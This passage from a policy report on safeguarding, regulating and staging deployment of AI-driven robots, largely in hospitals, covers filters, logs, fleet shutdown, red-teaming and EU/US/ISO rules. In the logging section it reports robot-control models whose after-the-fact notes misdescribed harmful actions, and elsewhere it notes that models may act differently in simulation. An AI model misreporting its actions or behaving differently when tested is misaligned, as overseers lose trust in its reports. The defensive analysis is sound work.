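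A filter has more information to use if it receives images of the scene. Chen and colleagues tried an AI judge that checked the camera images and could hold the robot still, but it missed dangers the judging model did not recognise. They also trained robot models on examples of refusal. Those models tended to learn superficial cues, which failed when a safe scene and a dangerous one looked alike.

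A robot's refusal can cause harm, for example when it declines to bring scissors to a nurse who needs to cut away clothing. Hospitals should expect refusals to reduce careless misuse, but assume that a determined person can get around them.

### Limits on force, speed and location

Physical limits work whatever the reason for an order. A moving robot has kinetic energy

*E* = ½*mv*²

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. A 70-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre per second has 35 joules, and halving the speed cuts this to under 9. Vermeer and colleagues suggest slower housekeeping robots, and eldercare robots with limited grip strength and range of motion. The limits should sit in a separate controller that neither the AI model nor an ordinary user can change.

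Force limits do not reduce the risks from a medicine bottle left beside a child, or from a camera. A limit can also create danger if it leaves the robot too weak to support a patient halfway through a lift. If the permitted force varies with the task to avoid this, anyone who can change the task setting can also raise the limit.

Vermeer and colleagues also propose that mobile robots carry receivers for keep-away signals, which radio transmitters would broadcast around sensitive places. A robot could then obey a boundary without recognising it, which Waymo's cars failed to do at freeway construction zones. But an attacker who imitated the signal could halt robots or drive them out of an area, so the robots need a way to verify the signal. Keep-away signals also don't help against a hijacker who can make the robot ignore them.

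### Signed updates

With signed updates, the robot installs only software that carries a valid digital signature, which the maker creates with a secret key. This blocks software altered on its way to the robot. It doesn't block a harmful update that the maker signs by mistake or under pressure, and it makes the key extremely valuable to a thief. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a single software update could make millions of robots act for an adversary.

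One proposal is for robots to install updates only while at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. This makes it harder to interfere with the download and prevents software from changing during a task, but it could delay an urgent fix for a robot away from its station. Releasing an update to a few robots first protects less against sabotage than against accidental faults, because a saboteur can program the harmful behaviour to begin after the trial.

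### Logs, alerts and the search for a cause

GAO suggests an observability framework that would combine logs and live performance data from every component of a robot, so that people could work out why it acted as it did. The framework would track planning and movement in both single robots and fleets, and try to detect or predict safety problems early enough for someone to act. GAO says companies, standards groups and government agencies could develop it together, but doesn't specify which data to collect or what thresholds should trigger alerts.

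For the linen robot, a useful log would contain:

- each order, with its time and the account that sent it
- the camera images and the objects the model identified in them
- the planned steps and the movements the software commanded
- the robot's actual position, speed and forces
- the software version, any changed settings and all data sent out of the building
- each alert and what staff did about it

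Suppose the robot enters the medicine store at 3 a.m. Software checks its position against the areas it is allowed to enter, stops it and sends the supervisor on duty an alert with the order, the location and a short video clip. If nobody responds within a minute, the alert goes to hospital security. The supervisor can keep the robot stopped, call the ward or mark the alert as harmless.

A rule that bars robots from certain rooms is simple to check, but alerts for unusual behaviour are harder to make useful because misuse is rare. If a fleet receives 50,000 orders a day and five are misuse, a detector that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of normal orders will produce about 500 false alerts a day and four or five real ones. Staff would soon stop reading the alerts. Requiring several warning signs together, such as an odd hour and an unfamiliar account, would reduce false alerts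 but make misuse easier for an insider who keeps to the normal routine.

Investigators could then trace the 3 a.m. visit back through the log. If a nurse's account ordered it while she was at home, someone probably stole her login. If the order was for the linen store and the model chose the wrong door, the robot malfunctioned. If there was no order, they would suspect an intruder or a software fault. They would need a copy of the log stored where neither the robot nor its technicians could edit it.

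The reason for a model's choice is the hardest thing to record. A vision-language-action model outputs movements without explanation. The models that Chang and colleagues tested wrote short notes, but only after choosing their actions. In about half of the harmful episodes, the notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine next to a baby and wrote that it was staying clear of the baby. Such notes can suggest why a model acted as it did, but investigators should test that explanation by replaying the scene with one detail changed.

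### Privacy of patients and staff

The full fleet of linen robots could record 2 million hours of video a year, much of it showing people who are ill, undressed or confused. GAO lists privacy among the issues that general-purpose robots raise but doesn't explain how to protect it while logging in such detail. The log could expose a spy, but it would also be a target for thieves. Managers might use the log to time nurses' breaks, and nurses who expected this might cover the cameras or stop reporting near misses.

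A hospital can reduce the conflict by keeping some kinds of data longer than others. Orders, positions and software versions reveal less about patients than video does, so the hospital could keep them for longer. It could delete most video after a day and save only the two minutes around each alert. At 500 alerts a day, the clips would total about 6,100 hours a year, or 0.3% of all video. The hospital could also require two people to open a clip, and it could promise staff in writing not to use the recordings to judge their performance.

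Deleting video makes it harder to investigate misuse that triggered no alert and was discovered weeks later. The remaining records might show that a robot spent ten minutes in a patient's room but not what it did there. That loss seems acceptable for a linen robot in a corridor but is harder to accept for a robot that touches patients, and legal duties to report incidents may require the hospital to keep more records.

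### Suspending a robot or a whole fleet

Once someone spots misuse, suspending robots remotely can stop it from spreading. Remote suspension is most valuable when one flaw affects every robot, because a supervisor with a stop button can reach only the nearest one. However, a suspension command can't reach a robot that is offline, and it may not work on a hijacked robot unless a separate safety controller enforces it.

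Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the robot-testing lab Convergent Robotics, point out that shutting down a fleet may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. If 5% of 1,000 robots don't respond to a shutdown command and a team can visit ten a day, the last one will keep running for five days. One solution is for each robot to stop unless it receives new permission every few hours. But then a long network failure would also stop every robot that is working properly.

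Alt and colleagues note that keeping robots permanently connected also brings security and privacy risks. Someone who gained unauthorised access to the command that suspends a fleet could stop deliveries across a hospital group during its busiest shift. A sensible arrangement would let any supervisor suspend one robot but require two people to suspend the fleet. It would also make it possible to suspend only the robots at one site or those running one software version. The hospital would need enough porters to take over deliveries, and it should rehearse the handover.

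Vermeer and colleagues propose an order of priorities for shutting down a malfunctioning robot: avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then move to a safe area to await repair. Driving to a safe area is risky for a hijacked robot because the attacker may control its steering software, so the robot should come to rest where it is unless it is supporting a patient.

### RAND's case for less capable robots

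Vermeer and colleagues arrange their proposals as a pyramid. The bottom layer is safe design, including software that handles faults and human monitoring at crucial points in hazardous work. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, including liability for makers, mandatory standards and outright bans.

Their main design advice is to favour specialised robots. A robot should have only the sensors, strength, limbs and computing power that its job needs, and its maker should have to justify any additions. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid. For the linen job, a suitable robot would be a wheeled cart with no hands or microphone, which couldn't open a medicine drawer or record a conversation.

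They would also ban civilian sales of weaponised, generally capable robots that run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a person can. Even unarmed robots might need strict regulation, or a ban in sensitive places, if they combine high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run AGI.

They also suggest keeping AGI out of robot controllers and using narrow AI there instead. That distinction is already hard to make. In 2026, Sun and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both used general-purpose AI models to control robots, and regulators would have to decide which such models count as AGI.

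The abilities that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands also make it useful, and Vermeer and colleagues at RAND see few, if any, broad restrictions that wouldn't harm competitiveness. Bans would also be hard to enforce. Malicious builders would ignore them, legitimate companies might satisfy the wording while evading the purpose, and inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. RAND still favours acting early, while designs and standards are easy to change.

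The advice is more convincing for a single buyer than as national policy. A hospital that only needs linen moved gives up little by choosing a cart, but one with ten different jobs might have to buy ten machines and secure the software on each. General-purpose robots are meant to avoid that expense. The hospital could instead buy a general-purpose robot and disable the functions it doesn't need, although an attacker may be able to switch them back on.

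RAND's worst scenarios deserve less weight than its design advice. In one, hijacked robots and vehicles attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, but the paper gives no probability for it. RAND also warns that Chinese dominance of the market could allow surveillance and sabotage at scale. This is worth checking because China has a large share of humanoid shipments, but the paper cites no case of a Chinese maker using its robots this way.

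### Testing for misuse before a gate

A small pilot reveals very little about misuse. Suppose one in 10,000 people with access to the robots would misuse them in a given year. A year-long pilot with 12 staff would have about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while a fleet serving 50,000 staff would include five such people on average. The pilot is even less informative than this suggests, because managers choose trusted staff for pilots, and those staff know others are watching.

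Outsiders also have little reason to attack three robots in a closed store, but much more once 300 robots have access to wards. The usual statistics for rare failures assume a steady rate, but an attacker can choose when to attack and repeat whatever works.

Adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, fills part of this gap by having people try to misuse the robot before it passes a gate. The security company VicOne told The Robot Report that robot makers' ordinary test plans can miss conditions caused by cyberattacks. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2026, it ran a contest in which researchers tested how hacking could change robots' behaviour. VicOne has a commercial interest in this concern, but the point is reasonable because testers normally assume that the commands and sensor readings in a safety test are genuine.

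A hospital could test all four kinds of misuse. Staff would give forbidden orders in many wordings, and a tester with a technician's account would try to reach the medicine store. Outside specialists would have permission to attack an isolated robot, and another tester would try to copy its video unnoticed. The hospital would record whether each attempt worked, how long the alert and the suspension took, and whether investigators could identify the culprit from the logs alone. The tests also need a harmless equivalent of each forbidden task, so that a robot doesn't pass only because it can't do that kind of task.

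Alt and colleagues argue for tests on real robots because advanced models may recognise a simulation and behave differently in it. Their lab runs such tests, so they have a stake in the question. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, models refused orders at nearly the same rate in simulation and on real robots when they directed the grippers, but the rates differed by ten percentage points when the models set joint angles. The hospital can therefore reasonably use simulation to test many orders cheaply, provided it repeats the important ones on a real robot.

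When an attack fails, the hospital knows only that those testers didn't find a weakness in the time they had. If none of 300 forbidden orders succeeds, the rule of three puts the success rate below 1% for similar orders, but a real attacker will look for a different kind. The gate should require a fix and a retest for every serious attack that worked, and the hospital should rerun the whole set of attacks whenever the maker retrains the model.

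## What laws and safety standards require

Product safety law binds the company that makes a robot, workplace law binds the employer that uses it, and technical standards supply the engineering detail. All of them aim at a safe machine or a safe workplace. Outside a few fields, such as driverless cars and medical devices, they contain very little about how to expand a deployment from three robots to 300. A hospital that sets conditions for adding more linen robots therefore does so mostly by choice.

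### When the EU treats a robot as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if it does one of the jobs listed in Annex III, such as evaluating workers' performance.

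*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the EU's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that detects people in the linen robot's path is clearly a safety component. The model that moves the robot's arms is a harder case because its purpose is to shift linen, but it appears to qualify too, since a bad movement could injure someone.

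The remaining condition for a system to be high-risk under Article 6(1) is that it must need outside assessment. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. If the maker protects people with a laser scanner and a conventional safety controller, the learned model that moves the arms may need no outside assessment, so it would not be high-risk. This encourages makers to keep safety functions out of the learned model, which is good engineering, but the part of the robot that is hardest to test may then get the lightest checks. The wording also leaves it unclear whether a model that stops learning before sale is "self-evolving".

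### The new timetable

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than first planned |
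| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, a year later than first planned, and new AI requirements for machinery |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed April and August 2025 deadlines for standards. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

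Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to robots that are high-risk because of their role as machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under powers in an existing law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this should spare manufacturers from assessing a safety component under one law and then the whole machine under another.

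The change doesn't affect Annex III. If a hospital's linen robots also scored how quickly nurses unload them, the scoring software would come under the AI Act directly from December 2027. Requirements for the AI that stops the robots from running into nurses would have to wait for the delegated acts.

### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards have to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The person in charge must be able to:

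- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last item suits walking robots well because it requires them to halt in a safe state, and a humanoid could otherwise collapse onto the person who pressed the button. The item on automation bias is weaker because a maker could try to meet it with a warning in the manual, and experiments on oversight give little reason to think a warning would keep people alert.

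Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems. It doesn't require a person to approve each step a robot takes, and it sets no reaction time or maximum number of robots per supervisor. Lawmakers could hardly have chosen one number for every kind of AI system, so standards writers and inspectors must decide what "effectively" means. A sensible standard for robots would require makers to stage faults and measure how many of them ordinary supervisors catch in time.

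Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. The list covers the section containing Article 14, along with quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but it doesn't include Article 26.

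This omission is significant because much of what went wrong in the Tempe crash was in how Uber staffed and supervised the job. EU workplace law does require employers to train people who use work equipment, but that duty is more general and doesn't mention the authority to overrule a machine.

### What the Machinery Regulation adds

From January 2027, makers will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's health and safety requirements before selling a robot in the EU. Several of these requirements are new and aimed at autonomous machines. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. If software performs safety functions, the maker must make it possible to record data on the software's safety-related decisions, and each record must be kept for a year. Where relevant, autonomous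 mobile machines must also let a supervisor receive information remotely and stop them or send them to a safe position.

These requirements resemble operating limits, observability and supervision with override, but they apply to the robot at the time of sale. The regulation treats a later change as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment, only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it either creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk enough to need further protection. A manufacturer that plans monthly retraining from the start could argue that no update meets this definition, even one that changes how the robot grips every object.

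Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that the Omnibus leaves workers without AI-specific protection until August 2028, and that the eventual replacement may be weaker. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

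Part of this is overstated. The high-risk duties did not yet apply to machinery and would have started in August 2027 under the old timetable, so workers lose a year of protection if the Commission meets its deadline. Ståhl and Romani also write that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act. That is fair for data quality, bias and quality management, but the regulation's requirement to record safety-related decisions should help in a case very like their forklift.

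Their worry about the transfer is better founded. The Commission has to ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, which leaves it some discretion over the detail. The European Parliament and the national governments then have two months to object to a delegated act, and can extend this by two more, so to be safe the Commission would need to adopt the rules by about April 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act, but nearly all are unfinished. Ståhl and Romani also point out that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one.

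### The military exclusion

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3), which the Omnibus left unchanged). The exclusion depends on the purpose, not the type of organisation, so a private contractor's military robot is exempt, while an army hospital's use of AI to evaluate its civilian cleaners probably isn't.

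A company that sells the same humanoid to warehouses and armies has to meet the civilian rules for its civilian sales. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover an army's use of that model only for defence. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed and built for military or police purposes. An ordinary commercial robot that an army buys to move crates would therefore still have to meet EU machinery rules when it goes on sale, but national law and weapons policy govern how the army uses it.

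### US workplace law without a robot rule

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no regulation specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those requiring guards on dangerous machines and a way to shut off their power during maintenance. Where no specific rule fits, it can use the "general duty clause" of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

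To enforce the General Duty Clause, OSHA has to show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. This is fairly easy for a fixed robot arm, because it is well known in manufacturing that an unguarded arm can crush someone. It is harder for a humanoid that falls in an unfamiliar way after a software update, because the employer can argue that nobody knew about the hazard. A published safety standard would weaken that argument, since OSHA could cite it as evidence that the industry recognised the hazard and had a way to reduce it.

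According to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), OSHA revised the robotics chapter of its technical manual in 2022 with help from NIOSH researchers and engineers from the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group. The manual offers guidance to inspectors and safety professionals but adds no legal duties. The head of OSHA said at the time that employers are responsible for assessing the hazards of new robot applications and putting suitable controls in place.

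The law protects employees, so it covers a porter whom the linen robot knocks over but not a patient or visitor, who would have to rely on hospital regulation or sue. The duty also falls on the employer, who can't inspect how the model was trained and may not learn that the maker has changed the model.

### NIOSH's questions about humanoids

On 23 November 2026, NIOSH published a request for information about humanoid robots at work in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. NIOSH does research and makes recommendations, and only OSHA can turn these into binding rules. The notice contains eight questions and proposes no new rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). They cover such matters as:

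- which tasks humanoids could do
- how their safety benefits and risks might compare with those of other robots
- how they might affect workers, including their trust and workload
- which hazards deserve the most attention
- which tests or measures would show how safe they are in realistic working conditions
- which safety controls and design features should have priority

NIOSH also wants to know which research should come first and what prevention work is needed. NIOSH will accept comments until 22 February 2027.

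The question about tests is probably the most useful, because it concerns evidence that a buyer could use at a gate. NIOSH set up a centre for research on workplace robots in 2017 and asked for advice on its priorities in its *Request for Information about Occupational Robotics Research Prioritization* (2018). Eight years later it is still asking how to measure the safety of a humanoid, which shows how early the work is. NIOSH plausibly explains that experience with fixed industrial robots may not answer every question about machines that walk, handle objects and run software that changes.

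The National Institute of Standards and Technology has proposed a baseline test of humanoid robots' performance (The Robot Report, *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots*, 2026). The test could help buyers compare machines, but it would answer only part of NIOSH's question, because a robot that performs well can still be dangerous.

The CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, encourages robot makers to design out hazards, standards groups to develop best practices, and employers and workers to follow those practices.

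### What the ISO standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standards for robots. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, if a product follows a standard that the European Commission has officially listed, authorities assume it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

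| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots, such as factory arms, and their installation | Risks from the robot moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that balance under power |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, such as mobile helpers in the home | Industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Robots that balance under power in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public | Homes, public places, and medical and military use |

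The draft was proposed because the other three do not cover dynamically stable robots, which have to keep their balance. *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, the proposal published by the British standards body BSI, notes that companies were already using these robots in their facilities, though no ISO safety standard for them had been published or was in development. The draft applies to them regardless of how many legs, wheels or arms they have.

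In June 2026 ISO listed the document at stage 30.20, meaning the committee was consulting its members on a draft. ISO's national members still have to vote on a later version, and often vote again on the final text, so it is unlikely to be published soon. Part 1 covers the robot. Part 2 will cover how to integrate it into a particular job, which matters just as much, because the same robot is more dangerous carrying a heavy load on a ramp than empty on a flat floor.

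Even when it is finished, the standard won't cover every stage of a robot's rollout. Suppose the hospital's linen robot walks on two legs. Part 1 would probably apply in the closed store, where only staff may enter. Once the robot passes its gate and enters a corridor with visitors, the standard no longer applies, although this is where the risk to untrained people begins. ISO refers users to other standards for non-industrial settings, such as ISO 13482, but that standard deals with personal care, and a machine that delivers linen to a ward fits it awkwardly.

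The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person alone controls. It would still cover a humanoid that walks by itself and uses teleoperation only when it gets stuck. The draft also does not cover hazards from freezers, special hygiene requirements or dangerous loads such as acids, so a company that wants humanoids in a frozen-food warehouse would need to assess some of the risks without guidance from the draft.

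### China's standards system

China makes most of the world's humanoids, so its technical standards are likely to affect robots in many other countries. In late February 2026, a standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released the country's first national standards system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, the Chinese government's usual term for AI that acts through a physical body. Its six parts cover common foundations, brain-like and intelligent computing, limbs and components, complete machines and systems, applications, and safety and ethics.

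A standards system like this is a plan that sorts existing and future standards and shows which ones are missing. The individual standards, not the plan, set limits such as a maximum force or a required stopping distance. Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards from recommended ones, which companies may choose to follow, so the plan's value for safety will depend on how many of the standards in its last part become mandatory. Common definitions and tests could still help quickly, since a hospital can't easily compare two robots whose makers measure falls or battery life differently.

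A Chinese robot sold in the EU has to meet EU law, whatever standards it meets in China. That gives Chinese makers a reason to support shared international standards, which would spare them from designing and testing the same machine twice.

### Duties to report incidents

The best model for reporting robot incidents comes from driverless cars. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered specific makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. NHTSA eased the order in June 2025, but companies still had to report the most serious crashes within five days, including those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an airbag. They also had to file monthly reports on many less serious crashes of driverless cars.

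The order applies if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting it just because its software handed control to a person right before impact. A robot rule would also need such a time window. Otherwise, an injury might not have to be reported if a supervisor pressed the stop button half a second earlier.

NHTSA publishes the reports, so researchers and rival companies can learn from them. But the order doesn't require companies to report the total miles they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. For robots, regulators should require reports to include working hours from the start, ideally separated into hours with and without people nearby.

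The US has no equivalent for general-purpose robots. Employers must tell OSHA about a worker's death within eight hours, and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. But an employer may not know which software version the robot was running, and the reports leave out injuries to patients and visitors, as well as near misses. Makers of medical devices and consumer products have separate reporting duties, but these don't cover warehouse humanoids.

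The EU is closer to requiring incident reports for robots. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. The Commission must reflect this duty in the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The duty will cover only high-risk robots and won't extend to near misses. The AI Act doesn't create a public collection of incident reports like NHTSA's.

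Central reporting is most valuable for rare faults. Suppose 1,000 robots, spread evenly across 100 hospitals, seriously injure two people a year in total. A single hospital would see such an injury about once in 50 years and would probably dismiss it as a freak accident. A regulator that received every report could notice within two or three years that the same fault had caused several of the injuries.

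Companies object that incident reports expose trade secrets, attract bad publicity, and make companies that report carefully look worse than those that don't. The last objection is a good one, but clear triggers for reporting, such as any injury that needs treatment, would reduce the problem, as would penalties for failing to report. Near misses are harder to define consistently, so it would be better to collect them confidentially than to publicly rank companies by them.

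### Safe products and staged rollouts

Very few of these rules require a company to introduce robots gradually.

| Rule | What it mainly requires | Does it require stages? |
|---|---|---|
| California's rules for driverless cars | Permits that depend on test miles | Yes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A safe machine before sale | No |
| EU AI Act | A safe system before sale and monitoring afterwards | No, but it allows limited trials |
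| US workplace law | A workplace free of recognised serious hazards | No |
| NHTSA's crash order | Reports of crashes | No |
| ISO robot standards | Safe design and installation | No |

The closest the AI Act comes to phased deployment is Article 60a, which the Omnibus added for machinery and some other products. It lets EU countries permit trials in real-world conditions before a product goes on sale. The maker must agree a testing plan with the authorities and meet most of the conditions for other AI trials, including informed consent, protection for vulnerable people and oversight by qualified staff. Trials are also limited to six months, which the maker can extend once by another six.

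These conditions are sensible, but each country decides whether to allow such trials, and no manufacturer has to run one. The trials would also be too short to reveal rare injuries. If ten linen robots each worked 1,000 hours over six months without a serious injury, the upper limit on their rate of serious injury would still be 300 per million hours.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform after sale. The European Union wants the Commission to publish guidance on this monitoring, with a voluntary template for a monitoring plan, by September 2027. The monitoring could produce the evidence needed at a gate, but the law doesn't make the size of the fleet depend on that evidence. A maker could sell ten robots in January and 10,000 in February, as long as the robots met the requirements and the maker monitored them all.

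This is reasonable for an ordinary machine but less so for a robot with learned behaviour. Regulators could instead approve a limited number of units for a limited set of places, then raise both limits as the robots accumulate working hours. This would add delay and paperwork, which would burden small makers most, so such limits would be better reserved for robots that work near the public or handle people.

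### Gaps in the law and the case for voluntary standards

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, reviewed civilian policies in the US, the EU and the UK and found them insufficient for robots that combine AI with a physical body. They argue that existing safety tests do not suit machines that act with a high degree of autonomy and keep learning. They also find the law unclear about who should pay for harm, for example when a highly autonomous surgical robot removes a healthy organ. They list other risks that machine safety law was never designed to address, including robots that gather private data as they move around, job losses and greater inequality.

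Their criticism of testing is convincing, and the Machinery Regulation's treatment of planned updates is a good example of the problem. But their description of the overall situation as "an alarming policy vacuum" is too strong for physical safety, where employers and manufacturers already have broad duties. Their complaint about the confusing overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation is now partly out of date, because the Omnibus has removed much of that overlap, though this means waiting for the new rules.

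Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification, clearer liability and more safety research. They also support industry-led standards, which can give companies clear guidance while legislation and international agreements catch up. The industry's main argument is the same. Engineers at robot companies know how the machines fail, they can revise a standard without a parliamentary vote, and one international standard can serve buyers in dozens of countries. According to Ståhl and Romani, machinery makers who lobbied for the Omnibus also argued that simpler compliance would help Europe compete.

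The argument from expertise is sound, since it would be odd to write a rule on how a humanoid should stop without the people who build humanoids. The argument from speed is weaker than it looks, because standards bodies work by consensus, which is slow to reach when members are competitors. Companies put balancing robots to work before ISO had a standard for them, and the draft was still in committee in June 2026. Europe's AI standards ran so late that lawmakers postponed the law.

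Voluntary standards also work best when following them benefits the company. A shared test of battery life helps all manufacturers sell robots, but a duty to publish injury reports, or to keep a fleet small until the evidence improves, puts the first company that accepts it at a disadvantage to its competitors. Standards writers are well placed to specify how to test a stop function or what a log should contain, but legislators will probably have to impose incident reporting and limits on fleet size.

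## Healthcare: from hospital errands to contact with patients

Hospitals have to consider what happens after a robot fails as well as how often it fails. A delivery robot that gets stuck in a hospital lift wastes a few minutes, while a surgical robot that cuts the wrong duct can injure a patient for life. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes that even a robot that does a task well should get permission only if staff could notice a likely failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat the harm, and if something limited how bad the harm could get. Liu and Liu acknowledge that the proposal still needs testing, but it suggests a sensible way to rank hospital work by risk.

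| Use | What robots do now | Who supervises | What a failure may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying supplies | Routine deliveries | Staff load and unload, and the robot travels alone | A late delivery, sometimes a collision |
| Handling medicines | Pilots in closed pharmacy areas | Pharmacy staff | A wrong drug, which staff can catch until the patient takes it |
| Lifting and washing | Mostly research and specialised machines | A carer at the bedside | A fall, torn skin or a pulled tube |
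| Surgery | Millions of operations directed by surgeons, and experiments with autonomy on animals | A surgeon | Bleeding or organ damage, sometimes permanent |

### Carrying supplies

Nurses spend a lot of time fetching and carrying. *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing* (Sommer, Kasbauer and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,830 transports by nurses in two rural Bavarian clinics over seven days of observation.

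Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm, does some of this work in more than 25 US hospitals, according to its maker, Diligent Robotics (2026). In the company's announcement of a new model, an executive at Children's Hospital Los Angeles says the hospital's Moxi robots, which now number three, have made more than 40,000 deliveries and saved staff over 16,000 hours. That works out at about 24 minutes per delivery.

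That is a long time for one errand, and the announcement doesn't explain the calculation. It also doesn't mention the time staff spend loading and unloading the robot or helping it when it gets stuck. If this work took five minutes per delivery, it would total about 3,300 hours, a fifth of the claimed saving. The announcement gives no count of interventions, failed deliveries or collisions, so another hospital could not use it to set a gate.

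The new version, Moxi 2.0, has a faster computer, more sensors and a new AI model that learns from the whole fleet's experience. All its safety functions run on the robot itself, so it can finish a delivery when the hospital network fails. Diligent's chief executive says the first version often had to move conservatively and the new one can move "with more confidence". This may well be an improvement, but five years of experience with the first version are only partial evidence about a robot that moves less conservatively. A hospital that already has Moxi should therefore supervise the new version closely before letting it work alone.

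Independent evidence is scarcer and less favourable. *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a systematic review, describes a study of TUG, a robot attached to a medicine cart that pharmacy staff loaded and nurses unloaded. The robot cut the average time from receiving an order to sending it out by 29.6% and saved an estimated $14,100 a year. Nurses and pharmacists liked its performance, but nurses had to take over sorting and storing medicines from technicians. Problems with power and the cart also put the robot out of service at times. The pharmacy sensibly did not use TUG to carry controlled drugs or medicines that a patient needed immediately.

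A study that counted only the pharmacy's time would have missed the nurses' extra work, an example of the hidden labour Ando warns about. Trials also need to run until the novelty wears off. Few hospital assistive robots have had long field tests, according to *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots*. One exception it cites is a 125-day trial of a medicine-delivery robot in two patient care units.

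### Handling medicines

A robot that picks medicines can cause harm without touching anyone. If it puts the wrong packet in a drawer, the error may go unnoticed until a patient takes the drug. A barcode scan can catch many such errors, and a pharmacist or nurse can catch others. But after a run of correct packets, automation bias will make them both less careful.

Emancro is building a humanoid robot for hospital pharmacies. It takes drugs from storage, scans them, puts them in the right place, tracks how long each has been out and disposes of any that pass their time limit. *Humanoid robots slowly stepping onto jobsites*, an article in The Safety Mag, reports early pilots at Mayo Clinic and Johns Hopkins. The information comes from Modar Alaoui, whose venture fund has invested in Emancro, and includes no figures for error rates, interventions or time savings. The pilots are evidence that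 two leading health systems are interested in the robot, but other hospitals can't yet judge its safety from them.

As a useful precaution, the robot works inside a geofenced area, a zone with a boundary set in software, so it should meet trained pharmacy staff and not patients. A good pilot would have a pharmacist check every packet at first and record each error the robot made and whether the scanner or only the pharmacist caught it. The hospital could then estimate how many errors would reach patients if the pharmacist checked only a sample. It would also need the pharmacy's error rate from before the robot arrived, to compare the robot's errors with those made by staff.

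### Lifting, turning and washing patients

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists lifting and help with mobility among the ways humanoids might support carers. Existing machines are more specialised. *Barriers and facilitators in the implementation of mobilization robots in hospitals* (Warmbein, Rathgeber and colleagues, 2023) examines what clinical experts and developers think helps and hinders the use of robots that get patients moving.

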